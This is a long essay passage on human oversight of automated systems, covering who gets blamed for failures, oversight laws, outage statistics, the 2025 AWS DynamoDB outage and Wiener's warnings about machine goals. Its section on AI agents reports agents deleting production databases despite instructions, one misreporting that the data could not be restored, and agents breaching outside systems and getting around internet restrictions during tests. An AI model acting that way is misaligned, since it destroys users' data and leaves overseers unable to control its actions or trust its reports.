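Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

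Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident started, but had kept the reactor running. The presidential commission that investigated found problems throughout the organisation, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that so much of the blame fell on them when other people had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

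She finds the same pattern in the coverage of the Air France 447 crash. News reports concentrated on the pilots. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew the speed probes could ice up and had started to replace them, though not yet on that aircraft.

The rules for certifying autopilots encourage blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

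In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

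Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients said they felt pain. By the time the story reached the public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had also traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at American attitudes to blame, leaving legal liability aside. Her cases show how operators come to be blamed unfairly, but not how often it happens.

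They are still a good argument against token oversight. Suppose the telephone company has a clerk approve all 1,000 disconnections a month. She has half an hour a day for this over 20 working days, or 36 seconds for each disconnection, and her screen shows only a name and a balance. She will rarely catch a mistake, but if newspapers report the medical alarm case, the company can truthfully say that an employee approved the disconnection.

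Without the clerk, the company would have to defend the program. Removing her could therefore make the company more accountable, as long as someone with real power over the program takes responsibility for it.

### What oversight laws require

The best-known legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has several exceptions.

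Most of the loops that run servers fall outside this rule, because an autoscaler that goes from four replicas to six isn't making a decision about a person. The disconnection program does make decisions about people, but whether losing a telephone line counts as significant could depend on the customer. Significance would be easiest to argue for the customer whose father relies on the alarm.

Many other governments have adopted or proposed oversight rules, some modelled on the GDPR. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three approaches.

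| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by machines | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | In Canada, a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition |

The survey dates from 2021, and the law has changed since. Britain, for instance, kept its version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

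Adding any human step might be enough to avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions. The telephone company's clerk, with her 36 seconds per case, could be such a step. To close this loophole, European data-protection authorities say that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the British regulator says that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

None of the documents Green examined defines "meaningful" precisely, but three requirements recur in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. The clerk might have the authority to overrule it, but she clearly lacks the relevant information.

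Some guidance also treats a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a poor test when the program is accurate. The disconnection program is right 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 980 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who reversed 100 decisions at random would look more independent, but on average she would correct 2 mistakes and let 98 customers who should have been disconnected keep their lines.

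### Green's case against these laws

Green's main objection is that laws of this kind assume an ability that people mostly don't have. His evidence includes the experiments on complacency and automation bias described earlier, as well as cases from policing and the courts. For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

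Many American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Judges frequently overrule recommendations to release people, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges' discretion can therefore add bias as well as remove it.

Explanations and training, the usual remedies for automation bias, haven't helped much. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

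Green also thinks the laws can contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, which is the influence that worried the court. Asking judges to use their discretion doesn't settle how much influence the score should have.

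The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests. A score could change some sentences without determining any of them, just as one witness can influence a jury. His criticism applies better to the court's reasoning in this case, where the court defended the score by saying it had made no difference.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had falsely matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time, so detectives had to catch its mistakes in nearly every case. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use it.

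An agency can also change its description of an algorithm to suit its audience. Austria's public employment service uses one to help decide what support to offer job seekers. It promotes the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics point out its limitations, the service calls the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff have to review.

### Institutional oversight

Green would move most of the scrutiny to the decision to adopt an algorithm. His proposal has two stages:

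1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it must give evidence that they improve the results.
2. The agency publishes this explanation, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

Green wants the agency to reject an algorithm that violates basic rights, doesn't suit the decision or cannot be trusted, even if a human would review its output. In control-loop terms, his proposal would move human approval from each correction to the controller itself.

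If the telephone company were a public utility, it would have to test its clerk before counting her as a safeguard. It could plant 100 wrongful disconnections among her normal cases. If she caught only 10, the utility couldn't claim that human review made the program safe. It would have to improve the program, retest her with more time and information, or do without the program.

This is better than assuming that the clerk is effective, though it has difficulties. One is that people who cannot judge an algorithm's individual decisions may be no better at judging the algorithm as a whole. But the tasks are quite different, because a clerk has 36 seconds and one case, while a review panel can take months and compare thousands of decisions with what the customers turned out to owe.

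Keeping the approval up to date is harder. A company may replace the model behind an AI agent several times a year, and a public review of every version would be slow. Reviewing only the first version would leave the later ones unchecked. An agency could limit full reviews to changes that affect who loses a service, but somebody would have to decide which changes those are. Private companies also have no equivalent of democratic approval, although Green says that much of his criticism applies to them too.

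Some evidence does favor human reviewers. Green cites a study of a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also reports that people work better with algorithms if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. He leaves open how far such measures could improve oversight, but doubts they could fix it completely. His proposal allows them, since an agency can keep its reviewers if it shows that they help.

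Accuracy is only one reason for these laws. A customer may be entitled to put her case to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the program. That claim holds despite Green's evidence that reviewers perform badly, and even when a panel has approved the program in advance. The panel will miss some circumstances however carefully it examines the disconnection program, and a customer in one of them will need to reach someone who can turn her line back on.

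## Failures of automated loops compared with operator error

Engineers who want to remove operators often argue that people cause many outages. Automatic systems cause outages too, including some of the largest. Researchers have counted both since the 1980s, but their figures are hard to compare because each study defines human error differently and few record the failures that a person or a program prevented.

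### Outages that operators cause

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem computers, which were built to keep running when a part failed. He excluded new products that still had their early faults and disks that had no duplicate, which left 107 failures. System administration, meaning operating, configuring and maintaining the machines, accounted for 42% of these, and software for 25%.

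Gray still thought the administrators were very careful. They reported 41 critical mistakes in over 1,300 machine-years, or about one per machine every 31 years. Their mistakes made up a large share of the failures because spare parts kept most other faults from interrupting service. Gray estimated that the sample had about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. He concluded that the top priority was to reduce administrators' mistakes by building machines that configure themselves and need as little as possible from operators.

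*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) studied three large internet services. Operator error was the largest single cause of failure at two of them, while network problems caused 76% of failures at the third. Most operator errors were configuration mistakes, usually made during routine changes such as upgrades. Operator errors often took longer to repair than other faults.

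Operator errors caused fewer component failures than hardware and software problems did, but spare equipment hid most of the hardware and software problems from users. At one service, 296 component failures led to only 40 failures that users could notice, and at another, 205 led to 56. A spare server can replace one that breaks, but it doesn't help when an operator puts a wrong setting in a file that every server reads.

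A program that writes a file can spread a mistake as widely as an operator who edits it by hand, so automating the change is not enough to keep mistakes from spreading. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted better tools for operators, such as programs that check settings against known rules. They judged that testing the running service would have helped most, mitigating 26 of 40 failures at one of the companies they studied.

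A limit on how much one command can change protects against mistakes by both people and programs. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended from S3, the company's storage service. S3 took about four hours to recover. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before capacity falls below a safe minimum.

### What counts as human error

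Gray blamed maintenance for any failure that happened while someone was servicing or adding to a machine, though the evidence was usually circumstantial. This could exaggerate the share of failures caused by people, since a part may fail during maintenance by coincidence. But he also suspected that operators who caused a failure were less likely to report it.

Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component that failed, and counted operators as components. One of their cases shows how hard it can be to assign the cause. A service kept its record of past faults on one machine, with a copy on a second machine and a backup on tape. The tape backup hadn't worked for a year and a half, but staff gave fixing it low priority because the second copy existed. One evening the main disk failed, and later that evening an operator who didn't know this wiped the second machine,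 destroying the last copy. The researchers counted both the neglected backup and the wiping as operator errors, though understandable ones. They could also have blamed the lack of a warning that the main disk had failed.

In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) of Uptime Institute, a company that advises data centres, generally treat human error as a contributing factor and not a root cause. They point out that an outage after a faulty update may stem from a software defect, an incorrect change or poor testing. In their survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their serious outages. Roughly three in ten respondents called it a major contributor, and similar shares called it moderate or minor.

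The 92% is a share of respondents, not of outages. The question covered any significant outage in the past three years, so a company with five outages and one operator mistake could answer yes. When Uptime asked for the primary cause of the latest impactful data-centre outage, 45% of respondents chose power, and no category in the results was called human error.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) sorts failures that Microsoft and Google reported in their clouds into seven types of cause, none of them specific to automated loops. The most common type is configuration error, in which a person may have typed the wrong setting or a program may have generated it.

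| Study | How it treats human error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | Any failure during maintenance, plus operator and configuration mistakes | 42% of failures |
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | The operator was the first component to fail | Largest cause at two of three services |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Any contribution, in the respondent's opinion | 92% of respondents |
| *Cloud Uptime Archive* | No separate category | Configuration errors lead |

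These results support automating or checking configuration changes, which cause trouble under all of these definitions. They don't show that human error has more than doubled since 1985.

### How Amazon's automation emptied a directory

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an automatic system caused one of the largest outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and databases. AWS describes the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that share incoming requests among the servers.

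A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS updates them with a feedback loop. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan of which ones to use. Three DNS Enactors at separate sites apply the plans, working independently so that the others can continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

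That night, one Enactor fell far behind. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is the newest and starts applying it, but is unusually slow.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans until it reaches 140.
3. Enactor B applies plan 140 everywhere and starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check was correct when it made it, but is now out of date.
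5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100. Because this plan is now in use, the main address loses all its entries.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could no longer find DynamoDB at that address. Another update should have filled the empty record, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying one. Engineers had to correct it by hand.

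Acting on an old reading also caused the thermostat to overshoot and Kubernetes to add an extra replica in the earlier examples. In the AWS case, the two Enactors made the problem worse because their actions were harmful in combination, though each was reasonable on its own. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable.

### Fourteen hours of recovery

The engineers restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half.

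| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main address loses its entries |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | The records are correct again, but the server-management system stalls |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit its incoming work and start restarting parts of it |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system has re-established contact with all its servers |
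| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 2:09 p.m. | They switch it back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends |

The server-management system must check every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable.

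When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that each renewal timed out before it finished and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the rate of incoming work and restarted selected machines to clear the queues.

The load balancers then developed a different problem because new virtual machines went into service before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks sometimes failed even though the equipment was healthy, so the system removed it, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded and delayed the health checks, which triggered automatic failover, a mechanism that takes a whole site's load balancers out of use. Some applications no longer had enough capacity. Disabling the failover returned the healthy equipment to service.

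The engineers restored service partly by stopping automatic corrections. Afterwards, AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning them back on.

AWS's other remedies included more automation, such as a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose the checks wrongly fail six of ten servers. Without a limit, the other four have to do all the work. If the load balancer may remove only two, eight remain. But if the six really are broken, four of them stay in service and some customers' requests fail. AWS also planned to automatically limit incoming work to the system that distributes network settings, based on the length of its queue. That system had built up a backlog that morning.

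### When an overload outlasts its cause

The stalled lease renewals fit a pattern that Nathan Bronson and colleagues named "metastable failure" in 2021. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines it as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original problem is gone. A trigger starts the overload, and a feedback loop in the system keeps it going.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Customers' programs retry a request once if they get no answer within a few seconds. A fault then cuts capacity to 500 for a minute. A queue builds until every answer arrives too late, so the programs retry every request and demand doubles to 1,400 a second.

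The fault then ends and capacity returns to 1,000, which was enough for the same 700 customers a few minutes earlier. But demand is still 1,400, so the queue keeps growing, every answer is late and every request produces a retry. The service spends all its time on requests that customers have given up on.

With *L* for the normal load, *r* for the number of retries and *C* for the capacity, the service can get stuck like this if:

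*L*(1 + *r*) > *C*

With one retry, the service recovers by itself after a fault if it receives fewer than 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it appears healthy, but a short fault can leave it overloaded indefinitely. With three retries, this risk starts at 250 requests a second.

An engineer can end the overload by temporarily admitting only 400 new requests a second. Retries bring demand to 800, which leaves enough capacity to clear 200 queued requests a second. A queue of 60,000 clears in five minutes, after which the service can handle the full 700 new requests a second again. Raising capacity above 1,400 requests a second would also work.

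The service could also avoid the trap by refusing excess requests immediately. If it answered 1,000 of the 1,400 in time and refused 400, at most 400 retries would follow. Demand would fall to at most 1,100 and then at most 800, and the overload would end.

Retries are a simple automatic repair, but they make an overload worse, as they did on the internet in 1986. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe a later case in which an email program kept repeating failed lookups of user names after a faulty upgrade. The lookups overloaded the database, which brought down every service that used it. Engineers had to undo the upgrade and restart the database and other machines.

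Metastable failures can also have causes other than retries. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a common classification with four types. The trigger can either add work or reduce capacity, and so can the loop that sustains the failure. In the example, the trigger reduced capacity and the retries added work.

In 2022 Lexiang Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), retries helped sustain more than half of them, and at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Huang's team deliberately collected such failures, so the 22 cases are weak evidence of how common they are. The AWS figure is better evidence, but it covers only major outages at one company. Metastable failures may be rare overall and still cause a large share of the worst outages.

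### Automation in published incident reports

Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, studied the role of automation in incidents more generally. She runs the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents. She searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm", found 459 reports, and narrowed these to 189. She coded each one for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, or helped or hindered the repair.

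People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. Nash also found that automation often played several roles in an incident and could unexpectedly make the incident worse.

The outage at the messaging company Slack on 4 January 2021, which The VOID's *Episode 6* lists among notable incidents, is an example. A network problem left Slack's web servers waiting for replies. Waiting servers use little processor time, so the autoscaler removed some of them. As conditions worsened, another measurement made it try to add 1,200 servers in about 15 minutes, which overloaded the system that sets up new servers. The autoscaler followed its rules, but low processor use no longer meant there was little work to do.

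Nash's 75% figure shows that once an incident involving automation is serious enough to write up, automation usually doesn't resolve it alone. It doesn't mean that automation fails three times out of four, because companies rarely publish reports on faults that software repaired before customers noticed. Her search also favoured failures, since one of its terms, "retry storm", is the name of a failure. The finding is a good reason to keep people available, but it doesn't show that people would have caused fewer incidents by doing the work themselves.

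### Damage by AI agents

Hochstein expects stranger incidents as agents become more capable, but some of the damage so far has been ordinary. Before the agent in Cursor deleted a production database and its backups, an agent made by the programming company Replit had also deleted a production database. It belonged to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to make no changes. After the deletion, in July 2025, the agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

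These cases don't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the databases that agents change safely.

In 2026 the companies that build the agents also had to stop some of their own automated runs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

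In September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. At the end of September, OpenAI planned to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

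AWS also stopped its DNS automation after the October outage, but it could identify the fault it had to fix. An AI company will find it harder to decide when to resume, because it cannot correct an agent's behaviour by changing one line of code.

### Do people supply what designs lack?

Resilience engineering studies how people keep systems working in situations nobody planned for. Its best-known writers on software include the human–machine systems researcher David Woods, the anaesthetist and accident researcher Richard Cook, and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy. They argue that every complex system contains faults its designers missed and keeps running largely because people adapt. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook calls practitioners the adaptable element of such systems.

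On this view, counting operators' mistakes leaves out most of what operators do. The AWS engineers who revived the server-management system had no procedure to follow. They had to work out why it had stalled, try remedies without making things worse, and recognise that restarting machines would clear the queues. Nash also cites Sidney Dekker and Woods, who argued in 2002, like Parasuraman and colleagues before them, that automation gives people new work, such as finding out what the automation is doing.

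An advocate of removal could reply that such rescues only show the automation is unfinished. AWS's engineers throttled incoming work because the system had no adequate way to do so itself. Jacobson had already given internet senders a rule for reducing traffic on a congested network. After the outage, AWS planned to make one of its systems throttle work automatically, so at least part of what its engineers did that night can be automated.

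Data from Microsoft give this reply some support. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, not automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in services that run generative AI, compared with 13.7% in other services. Generative AI services are newer, so engineers may not have built good monitors for them yet. These services may also have different kinds of faults, because a monitor can detect a slow answer more easily than a wrong one.

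The reply is weaker if it assumes the work will eventually be finished. *Paper Review* (2016), a blog post on a study of 597 cloud outages, reports that almost every kind of cause can recur in large, popular services in almost any year. The services keep adding users and features, so old problems return in new forms. New automation also adds faults. The race between the Enactors could not have happened if people had updated the directory by hand, though they could not have kept hundreds of thousands of records current.

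Reliability has still improved. The share of data-centre operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025, according to Donnellan and colleagues. They mention investment in equipment and monitoring as well as better working practices, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to automation. They also say progress is slowing as systems become more complex.

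The two sides often agree about what happened in an outage but disagree about what to do next. Afterward, an engineer can nearly always describe a rule that would have prevented it, but the rule needed for the next unfamiliar outage doesn't exist yet. The resilience engineers therefore argue more convincingly for keeping people who can intervene, and their opponents for automating each repair once people understand it. A company that does both has to deal with the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

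Rare failures can also distort the decision. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the year, roughly the length of this one outage, and about 22 hours over the five years. Mudassir Mustafa, who runs a software company, warned in the same article that teams overreact to rare events and neglect the slow work that keeps services reliable.

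### Repairs and rescues that nobody counts

An outage record contains failures that got through. It leaves out the faults that automation repaired before anyone noticed, as well as the engineer who saw an odd reading on a Tuesday afternoon and stopped a bad release. Suppose a company's year looks like this:

| | Automation | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults handled | 10,000 | 200 |
| Prevented from becoming an outage | 9,990 | 190 |
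| Ended in an outage | 10 | 10 |

Automation handled 10,000 faults and engineers handled 200, but the outage record shows only the ten outages from each, which makes them look equally bad. Automation failed once in 1,000 faults and engineers once in 20, a fiftyfold difference. Comparing these rates is also unfair if the engineers received only the faults that automation could not repair. All 200 of those faults might have become outages without the engineers, who would have had 10,200 faults to deal with if there had been no automation.

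Even recorded outages often have no stated cause. In the study of 597 cloud outages, 355 had no known root cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* left AWS out of its analysis of causes because AWS had given a cause for only 2.1% of events. If companies are more willing to explain some kinds of failure than others, the published shares of outages due to each cause will be wrong by an unknown amount.

Better records would help with this comparison. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that operators often filled in the fields for cause and timing incorrectly, so the researchers had to read the written account of every incident. They recommended that internet companies publish failure data in a standard format, as aviation does. Uptime has a confidential incident database, but its annual analysis leaves out the entries that never led to an outage, which make up most of the database and include many near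 misses.

A company could start with its own systems by logging every automatic repair and manual intervention, whether or not it worked. To compare the two fairly, it would also have to assign the same kinds of fault to automation and engineers, ideally at random. It could do this safely for minor faults, such as one failed replica out of three, but not for an outage like the one at AWS.

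## Who sets the goal when the loop runs without people

A repair succeeds only if it brings a system closer to what somebody wants from it. In most of the examples so far, people chose that goal. The householder set the thermostat's temperature, and an engineer chose the autoscaler's 60% load target. Removing humans in the strongest sense would mean that no person sets or revises the goal.

A thermostat in an empty house comes close to a loop that runs without people. Suppose a woman sets the heating in her holiday cottage to 55°F and dies that winter. Her bank keeps paying the gas bill, and none of her heirs knows about the cottage. The loop works as well as ever, although nobody watches it or will change the setpoint. It still keeps the cottage at the temperature she chose, even though her reason for choosing it has gone.

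### Where setpoints come from

An engineer at an online shop first chooses the autoscaler's target load herself. She notices that she lowers it whenever pages are slow, so she writes a program to do this and gives it a target of 300 milliseconds per page. The company later adds another program, which tests how page speed affects sales and picks the most profitable number of milliseconds.

| Loop | Its goal | Where the goal comes from |
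|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | 60% load | Page-speed program |
| Page-speed program | 300 milliseconds per page | Profit program |
| Profit program | Highest profit this quarter | Owner |

Each new program took over a decision from a person but left a person to make another decision one level up. The owner could also let a program decide how much profit to give up for faster growth. That program would need a goal too, and so would any program added above it to set that goal.

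In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described a similar hierarchy in chess, with tactics at the bottom, then strategy, then the considerations behind the strategy, then the question of how much past experience still applies. Each level requires studying a much longer past than the one below. Wiener expected that people would be better than machines at some level for a long time, but that this level might "shift upwards and upwards".

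A loop that needs a longer history to make a decision acts less often. Suppose each loop needs results from 30 rounds of the loop below to evaluate that loop's goal. If the lowest loop acts every minute, the second acts every half hour, the third every 15 hours, the fourth every 19 days and the fifth about every year and a half. A person at the fifth level would need 46 years to see 30 results. People who move to higher levels therefore make more important decisions with less evidence.

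The mathematics of control doesn't require a person at the top. A chain of setpoints can end in a number that nobody looks at again, as in the cottage, or it can close into a circle. For example, two booksellers might have the same rare book, priced at £20. The first seller's program always charges 10% more than the second, and the second's always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.1 × 0.99, or 1.089, so after 30 rounds the book costs about £258, a price neither seller chose.

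Both sellers did choose a rule, though. In this sense a machine's goal always belongs to somebody, because a person picked the number or the rule that produced it. This is nearly true by definition for machines that people build, but it leaves open whether anyone now knows the goal, still agrees with it or could change it.

### Perfect control of the wrong quantity

Ten servers are running at 60% load, which is also the autoscaler's target. A fault then makes half of all requests fail instantly. A failed request uses almost no processor time, so the load falls to 30%. The autoscaler calculates that five servers would be enough and removes the other five. (The numbers are invented.)

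| | Servers | Load | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 10 | 60% | None |
| The fault begins | 10 | 30% | Half |
| The autoscaler has finished | 5 | 60% | Half |
| An engineer fixes the fault | 5 | 100% | At least a sixth |

In the third row, the load is exactly on target, so the autoscaler has met its goal even though users see an error on every second request.

The last row shows that fixing the fault then overloads the five servers, because every request needs its full processing time again, which adds up to 120% of their capacity. At least a sixth of the requests will fail or finish late until new servers start, and retries may keep the overload going after that. Slack's autoscaler failed in a similar way in 2021, when it removed servers that were waiting for replies.

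An outer loop that measures failures tracks the right quantity, but it won't help if its only action doesn't fix the fault. Suppose the team writes a program that halves the target load whenever more than 1% of requests fail, assuming that failures mean too few servers. When half the requests fail, the program cuts the target from 60% to 30%, and the autoscaler goes back up to ten servers. Half the requests still fail, so the program cuts the target to 15%, and the autoscaler goes up to twenty.

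Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure. That definition is part of the goal, and an engineer usually writes it before knowing which faults will occur.

### Wiener's warning

In a May 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it.

Wiener's first reason was speed. A machine that acts faster than people may finish its task before anyone understands what it was doing, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though his brakes work. Wiener thought an off switch wouldn't solve this, because people need information to know when to use it. He compared people without that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot feel their body's position.

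Wiener's second reason was that people give machines the wrong purpose. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him by making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried more about weapons. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that scored well but destroyed the country.

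A badly chosen goal and infrequent checks make each other worse. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, an owner who checks the warehouse every week finds 70,000 spare bottles, while one who checks after six months finds about 1.8 million. The owner can recover from a badly chosen goal as long as he checks often and can still stop the machines. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

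### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from its own games, and Wiener had used such programs as evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers.

According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Samuel said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing either in magic or in human will being an illusion.

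Samuel was right about his checkers program. He chose winning as its goal and wrote the rule by which it adjusted the weight it gave each feature of the board. He didn't choose the final weights, but they followed from that goal and that rule.

Samuel's reply doesn't answer Wiener's second reason. The bottle factory has no will of its own either, and it ruins its owner by doing what he asked. The same goes for the autoscaler. Samuel's argument establishes where a machine's goal comes from, but not that the goal is a good one or that anybody will notice in time if it isn't.

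The word "subsidiary" also covers very different cases. An engineer can trace the autoscaler's decision back to its formula, but she cannot trace an AI agent's decision back through its training, which is how Matthias's responsibility gap arises. The agent's behaviour may still derive from human choices in Samuel's sense, but knowing this doesn't help her predict it.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In drafts written for Wiener's colleague, the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger of machines is that they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", a danger the bottle factory illustrates.

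Wiener and Samuel largely agreed about the source of the danger but disagreed about how much worse a human mistake becomes once a machine carries it out. Wiener has the better argument, since a machine can repeat a mistake quickly and for a long time before anyone looks. But he argued from fables and imagined factories and gave no count of real failures. Samuel could fairly point out in 1981 that computers had done a great deal of good and that the disasters had mostly not happened.

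### In charge on paper

Wiener also explained how people could remain nominally in charge but lose control. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot fully have both. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome must have dominated their less intelligent masters.

The owner of the online shop could end up like that master. Suppose the profit program compares 10,000 plans for the next quarter and shows her the best three. She picks one, and nothing happens without her approval, so she is in the loop. But the program has already ruled out 9,997 plans by a measure she may not understand. If it counts only that quarter's profit, all three plans may include price rises that drive customers away the following year.

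To control the outcome, she would have to ask what the measure leaves out and sometimes look at plans the program rejected. This is more work than choosing among three options. Wiener warned in a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (excerpted in The Marginalian, 2019), that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" for people with robots to wait on them.

### Software that develops itself

Some researchers now imagine handing over the outer loop of programming as well. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) describes a future in which engineers write their methods and background knowledge as instructions for AI agents. A group of agents with these instructions forms an "engine" that turns a customer's requirements into a working program and keeps it up to date.

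Engineers would then repair the engine and let it handle the programs. If an invoicing program rounds tax incorrectly today, a programmer corrects the faulty line. In this scenario, she would find and correct the instruction that led the agents to write that line, so the engine's later programs would also round tax correctly. If her correction is wrong, those programs will repeat the mistake.

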